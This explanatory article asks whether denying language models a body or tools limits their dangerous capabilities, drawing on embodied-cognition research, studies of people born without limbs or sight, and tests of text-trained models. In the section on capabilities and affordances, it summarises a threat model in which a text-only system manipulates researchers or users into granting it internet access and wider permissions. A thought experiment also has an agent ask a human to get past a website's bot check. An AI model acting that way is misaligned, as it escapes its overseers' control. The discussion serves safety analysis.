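# Does denying AI a body and tools limit its dangerous capabilities?

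## What it means to withhold a body or tools

One proposed way to keep artificial intelligence (AI) safe is to restrict its contact with the world. The systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next and can therefore hold conversations, write software and answer questions on most subjects. By itself, a language model only produces text. It needs extra equipment to search the web or move a robot, which a developer may choose not to attach. Some people expect a model without such equipment to stay fairly harmless because they think intelligence needs a body. Others expect this because a system that cannot act seems unable to hurt anyone.

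Suppose a company's website goes down, and an employee describes the fault to a model that can only exchange messages. The model replies with a likely cause, some commands to try and a guess at which disk has failed. The employee runs the commands, reports the results and eventually swaps the disk. If the same model had a browser, a code interpreter (a program that runs the code a model writes) and a robot arm in the server room, it could run the commands, read the error messages, correct its mistakes, order a disk and fit it. Its training would be the same, but it could check its work and finish the job without the employee.

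A tool is anything a model can use to do more than produce text, such as web search, code execution, a browser, a payment account, or a laboratory robot. Tool access is the set of tools a model may use in a given deployment. Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world, so a laboratory robot is both a tool and a rudimentary body. A human intermediary is a person, such as an employee, who carries out what a model has written.

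It also matters whether the developer withholds a body or tools during training or during use. Text-only training uses written material alone, without images, sound or action. In text-only use, the model can only read and write messages, however its developer trained it. A company can train a model on pictures and the results of running code, then offer it to the public as a text-only chatbot.

### Two arguments for withholding

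The missing-body argument runs as follows.

1. Abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as planning an attack on a power grid, draw on a general understanding of how the world works.
2. Only a system with a body, which senses the world and acts on it, can acquire that understanding.
3. A language model has no body.
4. So a language model will stay limited, however much text it learns from.

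The missing-tools argument makes no claim about understanding.

1. Harm is a change in the world: an injury, a damaged machine, an emptied bank account.
2. To bring about such a change, a system needs some channel through which to act.
3. A model in text-only use has no such channel.
4. So the model stays harmless, however able it is.

The missing-body argument depends on a limit on learning, meaning that a system trained without a body never acquires certain abilities. For the argument to hold, this limit would have to be severe and cover the dangerous abilities in particular. The missing-tools argument depends on a limit on effect, meaning that the system has the ability to produce certain results but lacks the means to act. Its defenders can accept that the model is highly intelligent. People who favour systems that answer questions but do not act usually have this argument in mind.

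A limit on performance means that the system has an ability but uses it worse because it cannot look things up, calculate or test its work. Neither argument depends on such a limit, but it is the one the broken website shows most clearly. It supports a more modest hope, that a model without tools will do dangerous work badly for some years. The delay lasts until a newer model without tools can match an older model with them.

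The two arguments also depend on different conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim of each type. In one, the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. In the other, the system could cause serious harm but restrictions prevent it from doing so, provided that nobody modifies the system to lift the restrictions and nobody steals its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The missing-tools argument depends on both conditions, since a thief with a copy of the weights can attach any tools they like. The missing-body argument seems to depend on them less, but someone could still give the model a robot and continue training it.

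The weak point of the missing-tools argument is its third step. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) contains a careful version of the underlying idea, that only embodied systems can "directly" cause physical harm or damage property. The word "directly" matters because a person who follows a model's instructions can cause the harm instead. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give a similar answer to the objection that AI has no body. They accept that a model without external tools has fewer opportunities to act directly, but argue that people and other software may act on its output, as when a well-intentioned user follows a mistaken recommendation. They treat a robotic body as one channel of influence alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators.

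### Does thought need a body?

The second step of the missing-body argument comes from embodied cognition, a family of views in philosophy and psychology on which thinking depends on the body. The strong thesis is that thought requires a body. The weak thesis is that a body shapes and aids thought, so a mind without one would work differently, learn some things slowly and perhaps never learn a few others. The missing-body argument needs the strong thesis, or something close to it. If only the weak thesis is true, a disembodied system lacks some abilities, and researchers would have to check case by case whether the dangerous ones are among them. Studying people born without limbs or sight is one way to test the strong thesis.

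Part of its appeal comes from a puzzle about meaning. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, and not just to the people who read them. He compared this to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese, so that every definition leads to more symbols. Harnad thought this would be difficult but possible for someone learning Chinese as a second language, since code-breakers do something similar with ancient languages by relying on a first language and a lifetime's experience of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, because that learner lacks grounding, the link between symbols and the things they stand for.

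Harnad's proposed solution starts with the senses. A system would form copies of the patterns that reach its sensors, which is enough to tell one horse from another. It would then learn to detect the features that reliably distinguish horses from mules and donkeys. The word "horse" would name whatever the detector picks out, and further words could be defined using words already grounded in this way. This requires sensors and learning, but not obviously a body that can move. Harnad also rejected the idea that engineers could build the symbol-handling part first and add cameras later, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is nearly the whole problem of cognition. If he is right, a developer who trains a model only on text withholds a great deal from it.

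Harnad, however, was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models are neural networks, which Harnad did not count as symbol systems and even proposed as the mechanism for learning the detectors. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about whether a neural network can acquire grounding from text, and measurements of what such models learn about the physical world now provide relevant evidence.

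In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked for more than sensors and gave two reasons why a body is critical. The first is that only a machine with real sensors and motors proves that its design can cope with the real world, because researchers who simulate the world can fool themselves about what is hard. The second is that a chain of definitions has to stop somewhere, and Brooks held that only physical grounding can stop it and give symbols meaning. On this view, an agent that does not continually perceive the world and take part in it has only random symbols. This second argument is the strong thesis without qualification. The first argument does not support that thesis, even if it is correct, because a design can work before anyone has proved that it does.

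Brooks also quoted Alan Turing, who judged in the late 1940s that teaching a machine languages would depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible". Turing recommended starting with games and code-breaking instead. His forecast about languages was wrong, since language models learned them from text, without locomotion.

An early reply to Brooks separated acting from having a body. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, and proposed studying agents inside operating systems and databases, which are real environments though not physical ones. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, described a working "softbot", or software robot, that acted through programs that sent mail, transferred files and logged in to other machines, and sensed through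 the search services of the early internet. Etzioni's claim was about how to do research, so it does not refute the strong thesis, but the softbot is a clear example of a system with many tools and no body.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, use a similar separation to attack the strong thesis itself. They define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as giving symbols consistent meanings by tying them to things in a reality outside the symbols. They define an agent as anything that senses and acts in a continuous loop, which may run entirely inside a computer. They collect five published definitions of intelligence and argue that a system meets all five if it has four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience.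 They then ask whether each property needs grounding and whether it needs a body.

To be motivated, a system must rank some states of affairs above others. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so something outside the symbols must supply it. In living things, the drive to survive supplies it, which is why several theories tie intelligence to life. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just a difficult goal pursued over a long time in a changing environment. A complex enough goal in a complex enough digital environment could also supply the ranking.

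Language models have been cited as proof that prediction needs neither grounding nor a body, because they produce convincing language using only statistical patterns in a very large amount of text.

Ma and Narayanan hold that an agent learns cause and effect by acting and observing what follows, in an environment with consistent rules. A program without this loop, they argue, could mimic patterns but could not generalise beyond its training. For example, someone who only watches a barometer will notice that the needle falls before storms, but would have to push the needle down to learn whether that brings on a storm. The environment has to respond to the agent's actions, but it does not have to be physical.

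Finally, learning from experience requires a way to tell good states from bad ones and a way to move towards the good ones. Programs that taught themselves chess and Go did this without bodies. Ma and Narayanan also count training on human ratings of a model's answers as a way to supply the judgments of good and bad, so by their standard an ordinary chatbot already has some grounding.

From these steps they conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. The claim about the body is better supported. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and a system without a body can have all four, then such a system can be intelligent. To show that grounding is necessary, they must also show that nothing could count as intelligent without at least one of the properties that depend on it. They argue briefly that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions, but this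 argument depends on how one reads those definitions.

The definition of "embodiment" matters at least as much. Some researchers use the term "virtual embodiment" when an agent controls a simulated body in a simulated world. Brooks emphasized the immediate feedback from a robot's actions to its sensations, and a program that acts on the internet gets feedback of that kind. A defender of the strong thesis could therefore say that such a program has a body in the relevant sense, which would make the dispute largely about what to call a body. Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that interpreting their terms differently could lead to different conclusions.

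In Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment, a language model runs on a server, keeps files as its memory, writes its own software tools and uses the internet. A cooperative human sets it a goal, such as earning a certain sum of money by a deadline. The model might sell code repairs, data processing or small utilities, compare the returns and expand whatever pays best. It can ask the human to transfer money, verify an identity or get past a website's check for bots. The human follows direct instructions and contributes no ideas. Ma and Narayanan argue that such an agent, implemented optimally and with essentially free computing power, could carry out arbitrarily complex tasks about as well as the human helping it. They did not build the agent, so their claim is only about what is possible in principle. The example is still useful because it describes a system denied only a body, with a human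 to do whatever its tools cannot.

They partly accept two objections. The first is that digital environments carry too little information, and that some knowledge from physical experience is never put into words. They reply that digital signals can represent continuous ones and that combining text with images and sound conveys more information, but they expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodied systems, because a consistent simulated world is hard to build. The second objection concerns physical intuition, the everyday sense of how objects fall, slide and break. They hold that a system could learn it from recordings, given enough data and computing power, but they call that route extremely inefficient and allow that bodily experience may be the only practical one. This position comes close to the weak thesis and allows for a real limit on learning tasks that involve handling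 things.

Ma and Narayanan's argument weakens the case for withholding a body but leaves the case for withholding tools open. It even strengthens the case for withholding tools in one respect, because if agents learn causes by interacting, a model that never interacts with anything should understand causes poorly. But the interaction has to be missing from training, so a developer who removes the code interpreter only when the model goes on sale has removed it too late. Text also contains records of other people's interactions, so a model that cannot push the barometer needle can still learn from a book by someone who did. Ma and Narayanan would presumably answer that reading about an intervention is no substitute for making one. How far it is a substitute seems to be a matter for experiment.

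### The case that the body is part of intelligence

Others hold that a body does more than deliver information, so no amount of data could replace it. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, sets out the position that physical limits, the energy that thinking requires and the close coupling of sensing with movement are part of what intelligence is. One argument for this is that people speak of grasping an idea and treat "more" as "up", which suggests that abstract concepts develop from bodily ones. Another is that neurological patients who have lost access to bodily signals make systematically poor decisions even though their logical reasoning is intact. On this view, putting a language model into a robot does not repair the deficiency, because the model formed its concepts from text before it acquired a body, which reverses the order in which a child develops.

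Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, reach a related view by comparing humans with other animals. They say that achievements such as symphonies and complex scientific theories require invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness as well as language. They attribute the limits of 2025's chatbots to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness.

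Both lines of support concern human beings, who all have bodies. Such evidence can show that human thought uses the body, but it cannot easily show that every possible intelligence must. Bakshi recognises the difficulty of reasoning from a single example and concludes that nobody has enough evidence to rule out general intelligence in a system without a body. Bakshi instead argues that embodied grounding provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. This claim is stronger than the mildest form of the weak thesis, because it implies that a system trained only on language would still lack something. It does not imply that the system would lack what it needs to write a computer virus or persuade someone to hand over their savings.

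### Abilities and affordances

In the broken website example, one model had two very different ranges of action. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes a system's capabilities from its affordances. Affordances are the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that a deployment gives the system. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its present affordances to obtain more.

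In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, a model in storage has the absolute capability to chat but no contextual capability to do so. A model without an internet connection may be able to browse the web once someone connects it. If a model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse to an online calculator, addition is among its reachable capabilities. Taking away a tool therefore reduces what a system can do now but doesn't change its absolute capabilities. Only a limit on learning would change those, and such a limit is hard to confirm because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, tests of behaviour can show that a system has an ability but cannot conclusively show that it lacks one.

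Sources define "capability" differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, defines capabilities as the actions a system can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. By that definition, removing a system's browser also removes the capabilities that depend on it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", but this does not specify which tools it may use. So a developer who announces that a model has no dangerous capabilities could mean the model with its present tools or with any tools someone might attach.

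*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo Research, divides the matter more finely by distinguishing affordances from permissions, which are authorisations to use them, and from the deployment context, which covers the intended use and the setting. For example, a system may have an email account, which is an affordance, but lack permission to send messages without a person's approval. A developer can therefore restrict a system without taking the tool away.

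Under the older framework, even a text-only model has some channel for action, though its affordances are few. Sharkey and colleagues list the interfaces through which a system's output reaches the world, and they include monitors and the people looking at them alongside robot actuators and code interpreters. They describe a dangerous system whose only outside contact is a single terminal where researchers type to it. If its absolute capabilities are high enough, it might manipulate those researchers into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities would be large even though its contextual ones were small. Stix and colleagues likewise advise policymakers to account for the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances and permissions.

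## People born without limbs or sight

People born without a limb or a sense are the best human test of the strong thesis that thought requires a body. If the thesis is true, they should fail to understand whatever depends on the missing limb or sense. Someone born without arms should struggle to recognise violin playing, and someone born blind should not know what "sparkle" means. People who lose an arm or their sight later in life are a weaker test because they remember having it. Brain damage that impairs movement or vision usually impairs other abilities too, so researchers can't easily tell which loss caused a difficulty.

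Most of this research concerns simulation, the idea that people understand things by reusing the brain's systems for sensing and moving. On this view, understanding the word "kick" involves partly rehearsing a kick. Ostarek and Bottini (2021) set out three hypotheses in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*. Simulation may be necessary for understanding a concept. It may be unnecessary but help those who can do it. Or it may be neither necessary nor helpful, in which case the activity in sensory and motor areas is only a by-product of understanding. The strong thesis needs something like the first hypothesis, while the second is close to the weak thesis.

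### Recognising actions without arms

When people watch someone move, parts of their own brains prepare the same movement. Mirror neurons are cells in the macaque brain that are active both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same. After their discovery, the neuroscientist Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues proposed that this covert imitation explains how observers understand an action immediately. In their account, the observer's brain turns the sight of a movement into the commands that would produce it, and the observer recognises the action by knowing what those commands achieve. A person born without arms can do neither step for arm movements, because the motor cortex seems to hold no representation of limbs that never developed and the person has never used arms to perform the action.

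In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (2023), Vannuscorps and Caramazza tested eight people born without upper limbs and 27 people of similar age with typical limbs. Three of the eight had no trace of either arm. Others had a shortened arm or a few fingers, one had working hands just below the shoulders, and one also lacked legs.

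In the first experiment, participants watched an actress mime 20 arm actions, such as playing the guitar, with no objects or setting. The researchers cut each video to 14 lengths, from a third of a second to about two and a half seconds, and played the clips from shortest to longest. Participants guessed the action after every clip. Their score was the number of the clip from which all their answers were correct, so a low score meant they needed little information. The median score was 4.3 for the people born without upper limbs and 4.7 for the controls. In a Bayesian analysis, the results were about six times more likely if the first group was at least as good as the controls than if it was worse.

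The second experiment used point-light displays, which reduced the actor to 12 moving dots marking the head, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hip, knees and ankles. Half of the 40 clips showed arm actions, such as fishing. The other half showed leg actions, such as walking backwards, which viewers in a preliminary test could usually recognise even without the dots for the elbows and wrists. This time the missing limbs affected recognition. The seven participants who had legs recognised a median of 10 arm actions and 18 leg actions out of 20, against 14 and 17 for the controls. Their score on leg actions shows that they had no general difficulty interpreting the dots. The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the controls on both kinds of action, as one would expect if experience of moving a limb helps people recognise its actions.

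The third experiment tested whether fishing and playing the violin were just less familiar to people without arms. An actor mimed the same 20 arm actions in ordinary video. People without arms recognised an average of 19.9 actions, and the controls 19.5. Scores this close to the maximum could hide a small difference, but the first experiment was harder and also found no disadvantage for people without arms.

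The result on the dots led Vannuscorps and Caramazza to revise a conclusion they had published in 2016, when they had tested five of the eight people. Relative to the controls, three of the five recognised significantly fewer arm actions than leg actions in the displays, but the other two did slightly better on arm actions. The researchers concluded from those two that vision alone could interpret actions efficiently even in extremely poor conditions. They later reanalysed the data and found that about 30% of typical people would show a larger advantage for arm actions than those two did. The two might therefore have done even better with experience of using arms. Since this meant that motor simulation might still help, the researchers tested more people, and the larger group showed a clear deficit.

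Their new account holds that people recognise actions mainly by vision, with simulation in a supporting role. An observer normally recognises a familiar action by matching its postures and movements to a description stored in memory, without imitating it. When the action is shown only as a few moving dots, it may not match any stored description. An observer with arms can then covertly imitate the movement, which keeps it in mind for longer and may reveal what action it belongs to. Similarly, some patients who can no longer recognise letters by sight identify a letter by tracing its shape. The account also fits an earlier study, in which people born without upper limbs were also worse at remembering hand postures for a few seconds.

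A defender of motor simulation can reply that the visual systems of people born without arms may have compensated by becoming unusually good at recognising arm movements, while everyone else still relies on imitation. Vannuscorps and Caramazza accept that this is possible but give several reasons to doubt it. People born without hands use the same network of brain areas as others when they watch hand actions. Some patients who lose the ability to produce actions in adulthood, when the brain has less opportunity to reorganise, still recognise them normally. One patient's motor areas wasted away over three years, but the patient continued to recognise actions as quickly and accurately as controls. Even if compensation does occur, the strong thesis is still false, because a brain that can learn to recognise violin playing by another route doesn't need arms to recognise it.

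Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, studied 11 people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that paralyses the face from birth. Two of them met a strict standard for normal performance on all five tests of recognising expressions, and they tended to make the same mistakes as the controls. Even two such people count against the claim that everyone must imitate expressions to recognise them efficiently, though the evidence is slightly weaker because both could make very small movements of the mouth and eyelids. The other nine missed the standard on at least one test, but the syndrome often affects vision and other abilities, so the paralysis may not have caused their difficulties.

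Ostarek and Bottini warn against concluding too much from such cases, because a person who lacks one channel of experience still has others. Someone born without arms has watched other people use theirs for years, and could perhaps simulate the sight of an action instead of the feeling of doing it. Studies of such people count against the claim that motor simulation is necessary, but they leave open whether some kind of simulation is. A better test needs a concept that people can experience through only one sense, and Ostarek and Bottini suggest colour.

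### Words for things never seen

Philosophers considered what people born blind could know about the visible world long before anyone tested it. Bedny and Saxe (2012), in *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness*, quote the twelfth-century Andalusian scholar Ibn Tufayl, who imagined a blind man who knows his town so well that he walks through it without a guide. When the man gains his sight, nothing he sees contradicts what he believed, even about colours, which he had known only from descriptions. John Locke was less optimistic, and thought that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow while mistakenly believing that "yellow" referred to their texture.

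Observations of blind children favour Ibn Tufayl. In research from the 1980s, a blind four-year-old held out her hands when told to look. When asked to make sure that her mother couldn't see an object, she hid it in her pocket. She also understood that sighted people could perceive colour and that she could not.

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, measured how detailed this understanding is in adults. They asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to each rate about 2,000 pairs of verbs for similarity in meaning. The verbs included ways of looking, such as "peek" and "stare", and ways of giving off light, such as "glow" and "flash". On these visual verbs, the judgements of blind and sighted people were indistinguishable. Both groups distinguished brief looks from long ones, bright lights from dim ones, and steady lights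 from unsteady ones.

However, this result does not rule out all simulation. Ostarek and Bottini point out that sounds can also be intense or faint, steady or intermittent, and that staring takes a kind of effort blind people know from other activities. Blind people might therefore understand visual verbs by remapping them, or connecting them to experiences from their other senses.

There is some evidence that blind people draw on their other senses to understand objects. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people blind from an early age and 17 sighted people how strongly people experience objects through each sense. The blind participants gave ratings similar to those of the sighted participants for vision, but higher ratings for touch. Their ratings for vision may partly reflect knowledge of how sighted people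 live, since the question was about people in general.

Dutriaux and Bottini (2025), in *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals*, had blind and sighted people memorise phrases with their hands either on a table or behind their backs. Both groups were worse at remembering phrases about manual actions, such as taking a guitar, with their hands behind their backs. For phrases about seeing, posture affected only the blind group. Dutriaux and Bottini had expected this difference because blind people explore objects with their hands. But they had predicted that the blind group would remember fewer of these phrases with their hands behind their backs, and the group remembered more. The hands seem to be involved somehow in how blind people remember phrases about seeing.

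Blind people's knowledge has gaps when it comes to colour, which offers fewer opportunities for remapping. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, by the animals' shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' average sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Sighted people made consistent piles of white, pink, black and grey animals, but blind people did not.

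Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and how it lives, rather than learning it from descriptions. If they relied on descriptions, they should have known most about colour, which sighted people found easiest to describe. A blind person who knows that robins are birds can infer that they have feathers and wings. This method fails for colour, because polar bears, sheep and swans are all white but are not closely related. It also missed some details of shape and texture. For example, only the sighted group put hippos, rhinos, elephants and pigs together by skin texture. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports a similar pattern from gestures and lists of features. Blind people shared much of their knowledge with sighted people but differed in fine detail, most of all about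 animals.

Blind people's difficulty with animal colours may come partly from poor information. The title of Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis's (2019) reply to Kim and colleagues states that sighted people's language "is not helpful" for learning typical animal colours. Practical importance also seems to matter. Blind people know the colours of fruit and vegetables fairly well, and Ostarek and Bottini suggest that this is because a green banana is unripe and a black one may be rotten, whereas the colour of a wild animal rarely affects them.

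Blind people do much better when they can work out an answer from what a colour is for. The National Eye Institute (2021), a US government research body, described another study from Bedny's laboratory, which tested people born blind. Like sighted people, they understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also knew that two stop signs are more likely to match than two cars. According to Barratt, writing for the British Psychological Society's research digest, they could make similar inferences about completely new objects knowing only the objects' category.

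Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted people how many colours manufactured objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. Both groups gave higher estimates for the object in each pair that uses colour to serve its purpose, such as the fairy tale book, and the difference was about equally large in each group. A sighted participant explained that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant explained that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. Individual blind people's estimates still agreed somewhat less with those of a sighted reference group than other sighted people's did.

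Blind people might remap colours onto another sense, like the blind man Locke described, who thought that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from early life share the common intuition that red is heavier than yellow, although more weakly than sighted people. To test for remapping, Ostarek and Bottini turn to two brain-imaging studies. In sighted people, activity in a visual area that processes colour reflected similarities between colours. In blind people, these similarities were reflected in areas associated with language and abstract knowledge, not in areas for hearing or touch. This evidence is indirect, because brain imaging can't show that an area is needed for a task. But some blind people also know as much about colour as sighted people do, and Ostarek and Bottini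 conclude from the combined evidence that simulation is not strictly necessary.

### Evidence from people with typical bodies

Simulation may still help people who can do it. For many years, one of the best-known pieces of evidence for this was the action-sentence compatibility effect, which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported in 2002. Participants judged whether sentences made sense by moving a hand towards or away from their bodies. They responded faster when the movement matched the sentence, for instance when they moved the hand towards themselves after "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 participants, the effect was 155 milliseconds on responses that averaged about 1.8 seconds. This suggested that people prepare the movement a sentence describes as part of understanding it.

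In *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021), Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, including Glenberg, repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories. They fixed their methods in advance and decided to treat any effect below 50 milliseconds as negligible. After excluding participants who made too many errors or failed other criteria, they had data from 1,278 people. No laboratory found a reliable effect, and the overall estimate was essentially zero. Among native English speakers, the plausible range for the effect was about half a percent of the response time in either direction, whereas the original effect was close to 9%.

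Some supporters of embodied cognition have questioned how much this failure proves. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (2023), a consensus paper, reports that the results in almost every laboratory formed two clusters, with some participants showing the expected effect and others its reverse. It also calls the procedure complex because participants heard the sentences, had to decide each time whether to respond at all, and had to follow a direction signal that could change between trials. This complexity might have disturbed a real effect. But the original claim was that matching movements are faster, and an effect that reverses for many people does not support it. Even a reliable effect would have been hard to interpret because, as *Sentence-based mental simulations* suggests, participants might react only to the last words, such as "to you", and not to the meaning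 of the whole sentence.

Morey and colleagues say their result undermines confidence in experiments like theirs but has no clear implications for brain imaging or for behavioural studies that use other methods. Some of those studies provide better evidence that simulation helps. In experiments that Ostarek and Bottini review, people answered questions about words while looking at meaningless patterns meant to occupy the visual system. The patterns made them worse at judging whether a table is round, but not at judging whether it is furniture. In another experiment, with 205 participants, a visual task interfered more with judgements about words for things that people associate with more visual experience. Results for movement are less consistent. Squeezing a ball slowed people's naming of certain tools, but tapping a hand or foot had no effect on how people processed verbs for hand or foot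 actions.

The second hypothesis therefore fits the evidence best, at least for vision. People with a working sense use it when they think about things they know through it, and they do slightly worse when something else occupies it, but people who never had the sense can still learn most of the same things.

### From a missing limb to no body at all

Everyone in these studies had a body. The woman born without arms or legs could see, hear and move two stiff fingers. The blind participants had held bananas, walked through streets and talked with other people since childhood. A model trained only on text has done none of these things, and no human has ever been in its position. The studies show that particular limbs and senses are unnecessary for particular kinds of understanding, but they can't show that a mind could do without all of them at once, because a person who lacks one can rely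 on the others.

The evidence on colour applies best to text-trained models, since blind people learn about colour without any sense that detects it. But they learn through a language whose other words they have already connected to experience. In terms of Harnad's comparison, they resemble someone learning Chinese as a second language, while a text-trained model is closer to someone trying to learn it as a first language from a dictionary. Blind people's success therefore shows that language can extend grounding into a new area, but not that it can provide grounding from the start.

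People may also have an inherited advantage over language models. Someone born blind still has a brain that evolved in sighted animals. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025) reports that blind adults' brains have areas specialised for thinking about living things, even though their judgements about birds and mammals differ somewhat from those of sighted people. Part of that organisation might be innate, in which case a person born blind would start with some of what vision usually supplies.

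Other differences favour the model. If blind people know little about animal colours partly because nobody tells them, a model trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime may learn them more easily. Hauptman and colleagues found that a text-only version of GPT-4, which lacks touch and hearing as well as sight, gave estimates of colourfulness that resembled people's, though not perfectly.

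People born without arms had trouble recognising unfamiliar movements in degraded images, and people born blind had trouble with arbitrary facts about appearance that they could not infer. Reasoning about causes and purposes held up well. None of these studies tested whether people can plan a fraud or find a flaw in software, but both tasks seem to depend much more on that kind of reasoning than on recognising movements in degraded images.

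## What language models learn about the physical world from text

A language model trained only on text is a more direct test of the strong thesis than any person, because it has no body. If the thesis is right, such a model should fail at anything that depends on a body, however much text it learns from. Many current models also learned from images, which makes them imperfect tests, but comparing them with text-only models helps show how much the images contributed.

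### How models rate words

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compared how people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. One covers qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is and how easily people can picture it. The other covers how strongly people experience a thing through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through the actions of five parts of the body. For example, raters said how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving the torso.

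The researchers had each model rate the words four times, averaged the results and measured how closely the model's ranking of the words matched people's. For qualities that don't involve the senses or movement, the median correlation was 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.64 for GPT-3.5. For the senses and movement, it fell to 0.57 for GPT-4 and 0.35 for GPT-3.5. Both models exceeded 0.90 on pleasantness, but on actions of the foot and leg GPT-4 reached 0.58 and GPT-3.5 reached 0.38.

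The journal version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), added two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, and found the same broad pattern. It also added a test of how words relate to each other, such as whether "pasta" is closer to "noodles" than to "roses". On this test, the OpenAI models matched people's judgments almost as well for the senses as for the other qualities, with a difference of about 0.02, but for movement the difference was about 0.21. The Google models did worse on both, by about 0.23. Xu and colleagues suggest that people seldom write about how their bodies move, or that concepts of movement depend more on having moved.

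People also disagree about such ratings, so the journal version compared each model with individual people. GPT-4 agreed with a person at least as well as a second person did on all seven of the general qualities, four of the six senses and two of the five parts of the body. The other three models did not reach this level for any sense or part of the body. The title's claim that models do not recover sensory features is therefore too strong for GPT-4, which agreed with individuals about vision and touch slightly better than they agreed with each other.

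GPT-4, however, had also learned from images, and it improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales related to vision. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's rose from 0.26 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 on how easily people can picture a thing, and from 0.27 to 0.76 on how strongly they experience it by sight. Across all 18 scales, how closely a scale relates to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

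This evidence is only correlational. OpenAI and Google also changed other things between these models and have not published the details, so outsiders cannot isolate the effect of the images, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3.5 was already near the top on pleasantness, and the visual scales were among those where it had the most room to improve, so a more capable model might have improved on them without images. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a model trained on text, performed about as well as GPT-4, which gives some support to this explanation.

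### What models list and what they can rate

Ratings show what a model can produce when someone names the quality of interest. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also tested what models produce without that help. They asked 21 models to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, emotions and internal states, social content, and word associations. Answers for "art", for example, could include a colourful painting (sensory), awe (an emotion) and creativity (another abstract idea). Chlapanis and colleagues then compared the mix of categories for each word with that in people's answers.

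No model's correlation with people exceeded about 0.37, whereas two separate groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. The models listed more word associations and fewer emotions and internal states than people did, and they resembled each other more than they resembled people. The original human study used German words, which the models received in English translation, so language might explain some of the difference. But a second experiment, based on an English-language study with different words and categories, gave a similar result. The highest correlation for a model was 0.36, compared with 0.91 for people.

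The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues had them rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including colour, touch, emotion, morality and time. The best model scored 0.76. The main text gives the human ceiling as about 0.89, but the calculation in the appendix gives about 0.78. Even with the higher ceiling, the gap between the best model and humans is far smaller than for free listing.

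The table gives some of the results from Chlapanis and colleagues. The number after some names is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Trained on images | Free listing | Ratings, all dimensions | Ratings, senses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
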